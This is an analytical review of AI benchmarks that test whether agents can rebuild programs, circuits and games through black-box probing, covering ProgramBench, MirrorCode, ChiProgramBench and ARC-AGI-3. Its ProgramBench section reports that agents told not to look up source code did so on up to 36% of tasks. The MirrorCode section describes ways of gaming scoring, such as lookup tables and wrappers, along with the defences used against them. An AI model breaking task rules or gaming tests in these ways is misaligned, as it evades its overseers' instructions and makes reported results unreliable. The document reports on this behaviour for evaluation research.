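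Agents that took more steps did not reliably score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task and scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.7, which used 157. Across all runs, the correlation between the number of model calls and the share of tests passed was only 0.27, and much of that was because stronger models tended to make more calls.

Agents chose to stop in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Nearly all the others ran out of time, and only one reached the step limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not restrict the models. But the agents were evidently bad at judging when they had finished, since every one submitted a program that failed at least one test. The agents could in principle have found these mistakes by running the original program on the same inputs. The models in CodeARC also left many of their queries unused.

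The rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of their tests were much smaller than the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files. Some of the difference may be missing features, and some reflects the choice of language, since agents wrote 36% of all their solutions in Python, which tends to need fewer lines.

### Looking up the source code

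In early trials with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes recognised a program from its help text and downloaded the source code from GitHub. Yang and colleagues then gave four models internet access but told them not to look up the source. Nine language-model judges read the record of each run, and the researchers counted a run as cheating if at least five found a violation. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%.

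Most of the violations involved looking up source code. Some agents copied the project directly, and others installed it through a package manager (a tool that downloads software and its components) and read the downloaded files.

These rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models that cheated most. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party libraries that handlr uses. Five judges called this cheating, and four thought it was legitimate because the code was not handlr's own. The researchers blocked the internet completely. According to ProgramBench, internet access had not greatly improved scores except in the runs where agents cheated.

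Blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The ProgramBench site says the models had certainly seen these open-source projects, but argues that memory contributes little to their scores. Its main evidence is an experiment in which agents had to write each program in a different language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and barely changed for the rest.

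This is fairly weak evidence against contamination. It suggests that agents weren't mainly copying code line by line, but a model that remembers an algorithm or the wording of an error message can use it in any language. The rule also pushed agents towards Python, which some of them may write better, and this could hide a loss from being unable to copy.

A model that has read manuals and forum posts about jq needs fewer test runs to work out what jq does, even if it remembers none of the code. An experienced programmer would have the same advantage. ProgramBench therefore measures a mixture of prior knowledge, investigation and programming, and its scores may not carry over to a company's private software.

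### Scores since May 2026

About a week after the paper came out, co-author Kilian Lieret announced that GPT-5.5 had resolved the first task. It did so at two reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. One solution was in C and the other in Python (Lieret, 2026).

The ProgramBench leaderboard of 11 May shows how much this setting matters. GPT-5.5 almost resolved 1.5% of tasks at its default setting, 5.0% at "high" and 13.5% at "xhigh", with the same scaffold each time. The original nine models all ran at their makers' default settings, so the first results probably understated what some of them could do.

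Even at "xhigh", GPT-5.5 fully resolved only the task that Lieret announced. A large gap between the two measures is expected, because a task does not count as fully resolved if even one of its hundreds of tests fails.

A later model, Claude Fable 5.1, appears to have done better. Vals AI, a company that runs its own evaluations, scored it at 7.0% at maximum effort, third among 66 models (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). This appears to be the share of tasks fully resolved, because the margin of error, 1.81 percentage points, is what 14 successes in 200 tasks would give.

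ProgramBench scores for the earlier Claude Fable 5 may actually be those of the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was the public version of a more powerful model, with safeguards that refused some requests or passed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench. The benchmark's instructions describe the task as reverse engineering, which may have triggered the safeguards. If Fable 5.1 has similar safeguards, its 7% score could be too low.

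### Whether agents can discover everything the tests check

The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it could test features that nobody would find without seeing the code. This is the main objection in *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's extreme case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular secret string triggers.

Yang and colleagues had anticipated the problem, and write that they audited all 200 tasks and found no test that uses a command or option missing from the program's documentation. They accept that agents may not think of some combinations of documented options, but consider this a fair part of the difficulty.

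The LessWrong post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives a counterexample from the task based on seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences. It says the tests use two seqtk commands, hrum and kfreq, that do not appear in the material given to the agent attempting the task, and that the agent that wrote the tests knew they were undocumented. If that is right, the audit missed at least one case.

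An agent could conceivably find both commands by brute force. There are about 12.4 million possible names of up to five lower-case letters, and trying them all at 1,000 runs a second would take about three and a half hours, within the six-hour limit. But Yang and colleagues say they don't want to reward exhaustive random probing. A model that remembered seqtk's source code could also use both names immediately, so passing these tests may reflect contamination more than investigation.

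The ProgramBench site responds to claims that the benchmark is impossible by pointing out that agents can run the program on any input and that the original programs pass all the tests. This shows that a perfect solution exists, but not that an agent could reasonably find it. John Yang, the paper's lead author, told Snorkel AI that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark he helped create, tests whether models can fix reported problems in existing software, and models later became good at it.

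The later scores give Yang some support, since models that at first resolved nothing have now resolved at least one task. On the 13.5% of tasks that GPT-5.5 almost resolved, most of what the tests check must be discoverable or already known to the model. The scores don't settle the question for the rest of the benchmark. The critic's narrower point still matters for the strict score, since two undiscoverable commands are enough to make full resolution impossible. But the post gives only one example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

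A commenter on the post raised a different worry, that the test files list many ignored tests that the original program had failed, including 79 for one task. This is probably harmless, because the researchers discard any test that the original program does not pass every time, and the ignored tests are most likely the discarded ones.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* tries to fix such problems at the design stage. It is a set of 50 new tasks with the same basic rules and scaffold, and it does not repair the original 200. Vetto, which develops tasks of this kind, says that it found faults when it audited the original benchmark. It made several changes:

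- Five different models write the tests for each program, in up to 15 separate attempts, where the original relied on one model.
- A further step removes tests that repeat each other, so that an agent doesn't earn credit many times for the same simple behaviour.
- Some agents inspect each task for unfair tests and for leaks of the original code, and others repair the problems.
- Another group of agents tries to get a high score by cheating.
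- Human reviewers handle unclear cases and decide whether to accept a task.

These checks address the weaknesses that critics found, but fairness still depends on a judgement about what an agent can reasonably discover. Yang and colleagues had deliberately avoided that judgement. After several rounds of labelling, they decided that people could not consistently separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation, so they counted anything a user could observe. MirrorCode, a similar benchmark with higher scores, relied on manual vetting and gave agents example tests and larger budgets.

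### Writing a specification before the code

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would do better if they finished investigating a program before they started writing code. One agent probes the program and writes a structured specification of its options, inputs, outputs, error messages and unusual cases. A second agent, running the same model, writes the code from this specification and can still probe the original program if something is unclear.

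They were trying to prevent failures like GPT-5.5's on gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. In its fourth step, the agent saw a full list of the tool's groups of built-in functions. It didn't mention six of those groups in the remaining 25 steps and left them out of its program, which then failed 126 tests.

On all 200 tasks, the separate specification raised the average share of tests passed for each of four models:

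| Model | One agent | With a specification | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (medium effort) | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |

The improvement of 3 to 7 percentage points was statistically significant for every model. GPT-5.5 improved most on the hard programs, where its average rose from 31% to 40%.

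The effect on nearly complete programs is less certain. Chen and colleagues report that the share of tasks on which GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 1.5% to 6.5%. But the official leaderboard lists the same model, at the same effort and without a specification, at 5.0%. Either their baseline run was unlucky or their set-up differed. If the official figure is the right comparison, the gain shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1.5.

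It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the specification itself, because the two agents together did more work. Chen and colleagues argue that a larger budget would not have helped the single agent, since it always stopped by choice after using between 2% and 18% of its steps. But this doesn't show that more work would not have helped, because a single agent required to keep probing, or to check its finished program against the original a second time, might also have improved. Higher reasoning effort, which uses more computation, raised GPT-5.5's results considerably on the official leaderboard. Without a specification, GPT-5.4 mini passed 39% of tests in this study at medium effort, compared with 17% at its default setting in the original study.

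The specification stage made the investigation more thorough. Chen and colleagues modified the original programs to record which lines each probe executed. Single agents reached 49% to 55% of the lines, depending on the model, and pairs reached 58% to 60%. The hidden tests cover about 80% on average, so even the pairs probably never triggered some of the behaviour they were graded on.

The format of the specification made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini's average pass rate on 50 tasks was between 60.7% and 62.6% across three formats, compared with 55.9% without a specification. These tasks must have been easier than average, since the same model averaged 39.1% on the full set.

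Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests, chosen at random from the runs with a specification. In 26, the specification described the behaviour correctly but the code did not follow it. Some programs, for example, listed a command in their help text and then rejected it. In another 20, the specification was at fault, usually because it was too vague. For example, if it mentioned that invalid input causes an error but left out the exit code, the second agent might guess 1 when the correct code was 2. The remaining four failures came from the test environment. The sample is small, but it suggests that after a dedicated round of probing, agents fail at least as often in implementing what they have found as in finding it.

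## Rebuilding larger programs with example tests and large budgets: MirrorCode

In the first ProgramBench study, nearly every agent chose when to stop, and every one submitted a program that failed at least one test. MirrorCode, a benchmark released in June 2026, gives agents example tests to check their work against and a much larger budget. Agents did far better on it, and the best model solved 56% of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed the benchmark with METR, which measures what AI agents can do. METR also helped pay for it, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*.

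### Example tests and hidden tests

The 25 reference programs are terminal programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and compression and cryptography tools. As in ProgramBench, the agent gets the documentation and execute-only access to the reference program, with no internet. It must also write in an assigned programming language, which ProgramBench doesn't require. The public version of MirrorCode has 22 programs, each to be rewritten in six languages, for a total of 132 tasks. Epoch AI keeps the other three programs private.

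Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. To pass one, the rebuilt program must print exactly the same text as the reference program, including error messages and spacing. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test. On average, 34% of the tests are held out. The agent can see the rest, and a tool lets it run its code against them any number of times.

Visible tests make it easy to cheat by storing the expected outputs. If a test runs a calendar program for March 2024, the agent could write a program that simply prints a stored copy of that page. A lookup table like this could pass all the visible tests, but it would fail a hidden test for a month the visible tests didn't cover.

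An agent could pass the hidden tests by writing a wrapper around the original program, so the examiners copy its code into a separate, isolated environment that doesn't contain that program. They also compare the outputs outside the environment where the agent worked, which stops it from tampering with the scoring. To test these defences, Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current scaffold.

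The scaffold is otherwise simple. It provides a command line, a text editor, the testing tool and a way to submit the finished program. When the record of a session grows too long for the model to process, the scaffold condenses it, so an agent can keep working for days.

### The gotree reconstruction

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for editing and analysing phylogenetic trees, which show how species or genes descend from common ancestors. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251.

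The best reconstructions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They failed one test of a rarely used command for changing date annotations, so gotree remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule. Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect, which is accurate for most practical purposes.

If gotree has the average share of hidden tests, about 680 of the 2,001 were hidden. The agent couldn't have prepared for these individually, so its program must follow rules that work beyond the visible examples. If the hidden tests were a random selection and included the one failure, the 95% upper bound on the program's error rate for similar inputs would be about 0.7%. The result would be weak evidence about kinds of input that the tests leave out.

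Both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at costs of $100 to $400, according to the MirrorCode paper as quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026).

### How long a person would take

Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times as long as Opus 4.7 took.

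This range is a judgement. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast recorded before the full release, MirrorCode's lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, said that the project's estimates of human time were guesses made without data. His example was a program that converts Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, into web pages. The original is about 16,000 lines of C, about as long as gotree. He guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it, and called the guess "extremely speculative".

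A measured human baseline would be more informative than the estimate, because readers would know who did the work, what those people already knew and how many tests their programs passed. The estimate assumes that the engineer succeeds, so it can't account for people who fail, as 23 volunteers did in Mantovani and colleagues' exercises. Matching 2,000 outputs character for character is unusual work, and many people might give up with a few tests still failing. The estimate also can't show whether a person would spend most of the time learning what gotree does, writing the code or correcting the last few errors.

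The agent was still almost certainly faster. Even if the lower estimate is four times too high, a person would need 20 hours, while the agent took 14. But much of that advantage may come from writing code quickly, so the time difference doesn't show that the agent is better at working out what a program does.

### Solved and unsolved programs

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. These rates equal 14, 11 and 8 of the 25 programs, but they could also be averages over repeated runs. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Adamczewski had expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models could do many of its early tasks before its release.

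The paper also reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. This figure is higher because one success by any model is enough for a program to count as solved, even if agents usually fail to rebuild it. For example, if each run has a 10% chance of being perfect, 18 independent runs (say, three models working in six languages) have an 85% chance of producing at least one perfect result.

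For four more programs, at least one run passed over 99% of the tests. No run reached that level for the remaining four. Agents did worst on ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes and reformats it, and also struggled with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, an email authentication library.

The likely reasons are partly conjecture. A tool like ruff applies many separate rules, and when it reformats a file, one misplaced line break makes the whole output wrong. In algebra, x(x + 1) and x² + x are equally correct, but only the form that the original prints will pass. Email authentication depends on cryptographic signatures, where a tiny error changes the verdict. Agents also had no internet access, so they couldn't download existing libraries.

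Reports differ on whether any model has rebuilt one of the largest programs. The benchmark sorts its programs into small, medium and large, and The Decoder writes that no model solved any of the large ones. But according to the passage Clark quotes, Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt Pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. If Pkl counts as large, the paper is most likely calling a near-perfect version successful, as it does with gotree.

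Line counts can also misrepresent the work involved. The original code for one task, qsv_select, has 87,000 lines, but the agent only has to reproduce a program that selects and reorders columns in a table, and most of those lines probably do other things.

In one run, an agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. If The Decoder is right about the large programs, even this run did not produce a perfect copy. When models failed, they still typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

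A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objects that most of these programs are collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time. This is a fair description of a toolkit with 40 commands, and it may explain why agents can handle so much code. It fits Pkl less well, because the parts of a language interpreter depend heavily on one another.

### The current leaderboard

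Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses a different set-up from the paper, so its scores can't be compared with the 56%. It leaves out the ten small programs and has models rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Ada is much less common, so models have seen less of it in training. Models get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, each with up to 10 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and seven days. The score is the average rate of perfect solutions across the 15 programs.

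In the paper, agents had 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs and no time limit. The new token budget is ten times larger for medium programs, but the new seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day run.

Dropping the small programs makes the leaderboard much harder. A model that solved 14 of the 25 programs (56%), including all ten small ones, would have solved only 4 of the other 15 (27%). So a newer model could score below 56% on the leaderboard and still be much better than Opus 4.7.

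### What the memorisation screen can rule out

The reference programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for evidence that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such evidence and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

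The first finding is more useful because it suggests that agents don't need to remember a program's code to rebuild it, at least not in a form that the screen can detect. The failures show that remembering some of the code isn't enough for success, but they don't rule out that it helps. Famous programs are more likely to be memorised and may also be larger, so an agent could benefit from its memory and still fail.

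This kind of screen also can't rule out less direct knowledge, which is the same problem jq poses in ProgramBench. A model that can't recite any of gotree's code might still know the standard file format for phylogenetic trees and the usual algorithms for comparing them.

Keeping three programs private makes it harder for developers to train future models on those tasks, but a model may still be familiar with a program that was already public. Private, newly written programs, like those in SRE-Bench, better test whether agents can manage without that familiarity.

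### Why MirrorCode and ProgramBench disagreed

In April, Rein (2026) presented early results from *MirrorCode* as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. In May, Yang and colleagues reported that no model had fully rebuilt any of their 200 programs. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.7, so a difference in models can't be the main reason the two benchmarks gave such different impressions.

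| | ProgramBench, first study | MirrorCode, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About 66% on average |
| Limits on each run | 1,000 steps or six hours | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit |
| Programming language | Agent's choice | Set by the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tasks fully solved | 0% | 56% |

Stricter scoring doesn't explain the gap between the two benchmarks. Both require a program to pass every test, and MirrorCode requires identical text, which is stricter than some of ProgramBench's checks. The gap is also large when measured by the share of tests passed. Failed runs in MirrorCode typically passed at least 90% of the tests, while Opus 4.7 passed an average of 51% in ProgramBench.

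Size isn't a sufficient explanation either. The median ProgramBench program is about half as long as gotree, yet Opus 4.7 failed about a quarter of the tests even on the easy programs.

The visible tests are probably the most important difference. They show the agent which features matter and exactly what the output should look like, and when one fails, the agent knows its work isn't finished. Adamczewski similarly says in the podcast that precisely specified tasks let agents judge their own progress and keep going. In ProgramBench, an agent has to think of the right input before it can discover a mistake. If seqtk's two undocumented commands had appeared in a few example tests, an agent would have known to investigate them. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* recommends giving agents some or all of the tests, or at least telling them how many they have failed.

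A larger budget probably helps too, but mostly in combination with the example tests. The 14-hour gotree run exceeded ProgramBench's six-hour limit and cost about 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench task. But a longer limit alone would have made little difference to ProgramBench's agents, which nearly always ended their runs before the limit. More computation can help without visible tests, as it did for GPT-5.5 at higher reasoning effort, but it still fully resolved only one task.

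The choice of programs may account for some of the rest. MirrorCode's developers checked a small set by hand to make sure the documentation, examples and reference program gave agents enough information. Names such as giac_subset suggest they also limited some tasks to part of a larger program. ProgramBench's tests, by contrast, can cover any behaviour a user could observe.

A small set of programs also makes the solve rate less certain. In Snorkel AI's podcast *Benchtalks #2*, John Yang describes earlier work of this kind as case studies and says he wanted enough tasks for meaningful statistics. If MirrorCode's 25 programs were a random sample, a solve rate of 56% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is too small to explain the difference from ProgramBench, but it leaves doubt about how the same model would do on another 25 programs.

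The visible tests also limit what MirrorCode shows about black-box investigation. Clark sees the results as a sign that agents can make sense of an unfamiliar program purely through its inputs and outputs. The agents worked without the source code, but they had documentation and hundreds of examples chosen by someone else, which replaced some of the probes an investigator would otherwise have to think of. The hidden tests show that agents could generalise from this evidence, but not that they could have collected it themselves.

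No published experiment has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time. Researchers could do so by hiding all of MirrorCode's tests from the agent, or revealing two-thirds of ProgramBench's, while keeping the model, programs and budget the same.

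## Unfamiliar systems that keep state: anonymous circuits and games without instructions

Most programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode start afresh on each run. The same command with the same files gives the same output, so an agent can study one behaviour at a time. But circuits, games and many network services keep a state that depends on earlier inputs, as does the box that rings a bell on every third press. An investigator can't observe this state directly, so the same input can produce different outputs for no visible reason.

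Suppose a small device passes characters from a computer to a printer. While the printer is ready, each character comes out one step after it goes in, so even a thousand probes would fit the hypothesis that the device only delays its input. When the printer stalls for five steps, the device stores the first four characters and loses the fifth, which no probe with a ready printer could have revealed. The investigator resets the device and tries again, but everything comes out in capitals, because an earlier command had switched the device to capitals and the reset emptied its store without changing that setting. An investigator who assumes that a reset restores everything will look for the cause in the latest input and not find it. Active automata learning avoids this problem only by assuming a reliable reset.

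Hidden state also makes many more inputs worth trying. A circuit with eight on/off input pins has 256 possible inputs at each step, but about 1.2 × 10^24 possible input sequences over ten steps.

### Rebuilding circuits from their pins

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem with 18 circuits, including processors, an image decoder, a cipher, a motor controller and a network interface. The circuits are simulated hardware designs rather than ordinary programs, but they are relevant here because access is strictly black-box. Each circuit runs in an isolated environment, and the agent can only set its input pins, advance its clock and read its output pins.

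In the black-box condition, the agent knows which pins carry the clock and the reset, but it knows the other pins only by number and width. If a circuit uses separate memory, the agent also gets the memory's specifications and sees the traffic between the circuit and the memory, which can reveal intermediate results. In the guided condition, the agent also gets a short description of the circuit's purpose and of each pin's role.

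The probe can keep the circuit's state between requests, so an agent can stall the receiver, look at the outputs and then decide what to send next without starting over. The agent can also open a fresh copy of the circuit at any time, so an incomplete reset need not affect later experiments.

The agent has six hours to submit a replacement circuit as a list of standard logic gates and the wires between them. The original circuits contain between 3,700 and 648,400 such components. Hidden tests compare the two circuits at every clock cycle, so a correct result that arrives one cycle late counts as wrong. The functional score is the share of tests passed, with longer tests counting for more.

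Six models, each in a single scaffold, attempted every circuit three times with the description and three times without it, for a total of 648 trials. In each condition, 15.7% of trials passed every test. The mean functional score was 28.3% without the description and 31.8% with it.

| Model | Functional score, black-box | Functional score, guided | Full passes, black-box | Full passes, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
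| GPT-6 Astra | 75.9% | 78.3% | 20 of 54 | 25 of 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.6% | 68.2% | 21 of 54 | 21 of 54 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 21.0% | 13.3% | 7 of 54 | 2 of 54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3% | 17.8% | 2 of 54 | 3 of 54 |
| Qwen4-Max | 5.0% | 8.3% | 1 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |

The overall averages hide a very large gap between models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced 87 of the 102 fully correct designs. Astra ran in Codex and the other five models ran in Claude Code, so the scaffold may have affected the ranking. The weaker models did not fail because they probed too little. In the black-box condition, DeepSeek issued a median of 104 probe commands per trial, about twice as many as either Astra or Opus, although one command can contain many experiments.

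The description of the circuit helped little. The gain was 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 8.4), and three of the 18 circuits account for all of it. One reason may be that agents often worked out the type of circuit themselves. They identified the exact type in 183 of the 324 black-box trials and a broader class in another 24. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra recognised the Camellia cipher by matching its output for a block of zeros to a published value, much as the malware analyst in Votipka and colleagues' study had tested for Blowfish.

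All 51 full passes in the black-box condition came from these 207 trials, so recognising the circuit seems to matter a great deal. But in the other 156, the agent got something wrong despite knowing at least roughly what the circuit was. The designs are open source, so some models may also have remembered parts of them.

### Errors that the agents' own tests missed

One of GPT-6 Astra's successful trials involved a circuit that computes a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. The agent held the input constant and saw one nonzero result for every 1,024 samples. It also saw sums and differences passing to and from the memory, and inferred the type of circuit from these clues. It then explored how the circuit handles interruptions and found that a burst of at least 512 samples triggers a full block of output, and that a reset clears the control settings but keeps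 the data. The agent's final design passed all 101 tests.

Of the designs that passed only some tests, 55 scored at least 90%, and 25 of these scored above 99%. One near miss came from the network interface, which Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt perfectly in five of six trials. In the sixth, it tested addresses near the edge of the local network and revised its design to broadcast only within that network. It never tried 255.255.255.255, a special address that reaches every device on the local network, and this omission caused 25 failures. The original circuit broadcasts packets sent to that address directly, but the rebuilt one treated the address as remote and tried to look up the device that connects to other networks.

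GPT-6 Astra missed a rarer case in a black-box trial. Devices use the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) to find the hardware address that belongs to an internet address, and an inverse request asks for the internet address instead. The agent never sent an inverse request, so its design did not reply in two tests that required a reply, though it passed the other 167. In a guided trial, where the description mentioned ARP, the agent tried 12 types of ARP request, discovered the reply and passed every test. The description may have prompted this, but the evidence is weak, since designs from two of the three guided trials gave the right replies, compared with one of the three black-box trials.

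Other failures had more to do with timing and state. Opus recognised one circuit as an accelerator for attention, a calculation used in language models, but failed all 138 tests in that trial. It never passed more than one test in any of its six attempts at this circuit. Two of the designs never signalled that a result was ready, so the receiver could not accept any. Two others calculated some values correctly but transferred them at the wrong time. GPT-6 Astra avoided a similar mistake on a circuit that processes images for neural networks. Its design already matched the original when the control settings stayed fixed, but the model also tried changing them while data was moving through and found that a stage it had switched off still emptied its queue.

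Agents could have sent every input in the hidden tests through the probe, but as with ProgramBench, this doesn't mean they could reasonably have thought of them all. Gou and colleagues also point out that measuring the value of adaptive probing would require comparing it with fixed input sequences. Yin and colleagues made a similar comparison on simpler systems and found no clear benefit from adaptive probing. ChiProgramBench also has no human baseline, so it is unknown how many of these circuits a hardware engineer could rebuild in six hours.

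### Games that people and models start without instructions

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, did test people on its set of unfamiliar systems. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and what counts as winning. In RevengeBench, by contrast, the agents that reconstructed game-playing policies knew the rules of each game.

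The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and meant for testing commercial models, and the foundation guards the other 55 more closely for its competition.

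Unlike in ChiProgramBench, experimenting has drawbacks for the player. The player can restart the current level but can't return to an earlier one, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a restart counts as an action. A careless probe can also worsen the state, for example by making the player lose a life.

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants could attempt each game once, for at most 30 minutes. The technical report lists 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 458 participants.

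About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. This is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person can't. On the public games, 42% of attempts (145 of 342) succeeded. All ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. ARC Prize has not released the same figures for the semi-private games it uses to score models. It is also unclear which set is harder, since the technical report describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

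### How ARC Prize scores efficiency

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if there is an even number of people. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can reason between them without lowering its score.

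Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that completes the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline, then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those levels, it scores 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level. For the last level of bp35, it is the slower of two people's results. An agent that matches the baseline throughout a game therefore does considerably better than the average participant, who would often not have finished.

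Under ARC Prize's formula, an agent must complete every level to score 100%, but it can make up for a slow level with faster ones because a level can score up to 115%. ARC Prize's statement that 100% means matching the median on every level is therefore slightly too strong.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize published its technical report, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. Progress was slow at first and then very fast:

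| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for May and for Claude Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up, where it does better than Astra. ARC Prize's results table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the set-up. This is most likely an adapter score, since the table also gives GPT-6's adapter score.

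The two set-ups are scaffolds that differ in what the model keeps between moves. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and the model starts each turn with only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had pressed for this change. The Decoder reports that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and condensed old material. ARC Prize replied that it used the same approach for all models to keep the comparison fair.

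The effect on the next model was even larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard set-up and maximum reasoning effort. It was also cheaper to run with the adapter. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance could explain a small difference, but probably not one this large.

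It seems that Astra could work out the games but, in the standard set-up, often lost track of what it had learned. This is especially damaging when investigating a system with hidden state, because the investigator has to remember what happened earlier and which hypotheses the results have ruled out. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. The adapter contains no information about the games, so the model still has to discover their rules. Retaining reasoning was also not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have scored only about 23% even if OpenAI's settings had tripled its official 7.8%.

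The technical report had argued against scaffolds built for the benchmark. One designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but left its score on bp35 at 0%. The adapter is a general way of managing memory, so this objection doesn't apply to it. ARC Prize now reports scores with and without the adapter, because it believes a future general intelligence should also succeed with the minimal interface. The adapter seems the fairer choice for a comparison with people, who had no scratch pad but could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

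The visual format may explain some of the early failures. The technical report ruled this out because models could solve some games with the right scaffold. But *DiG-bench* (2026) includes text versions of five public games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, after scoring only 0.4% on the official benchmark in March. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The text versions can't reproduce all the spatial puzzles, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

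By September, models were clearly more efficient than the human baseline on the original games. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. But Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game if it covered all 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

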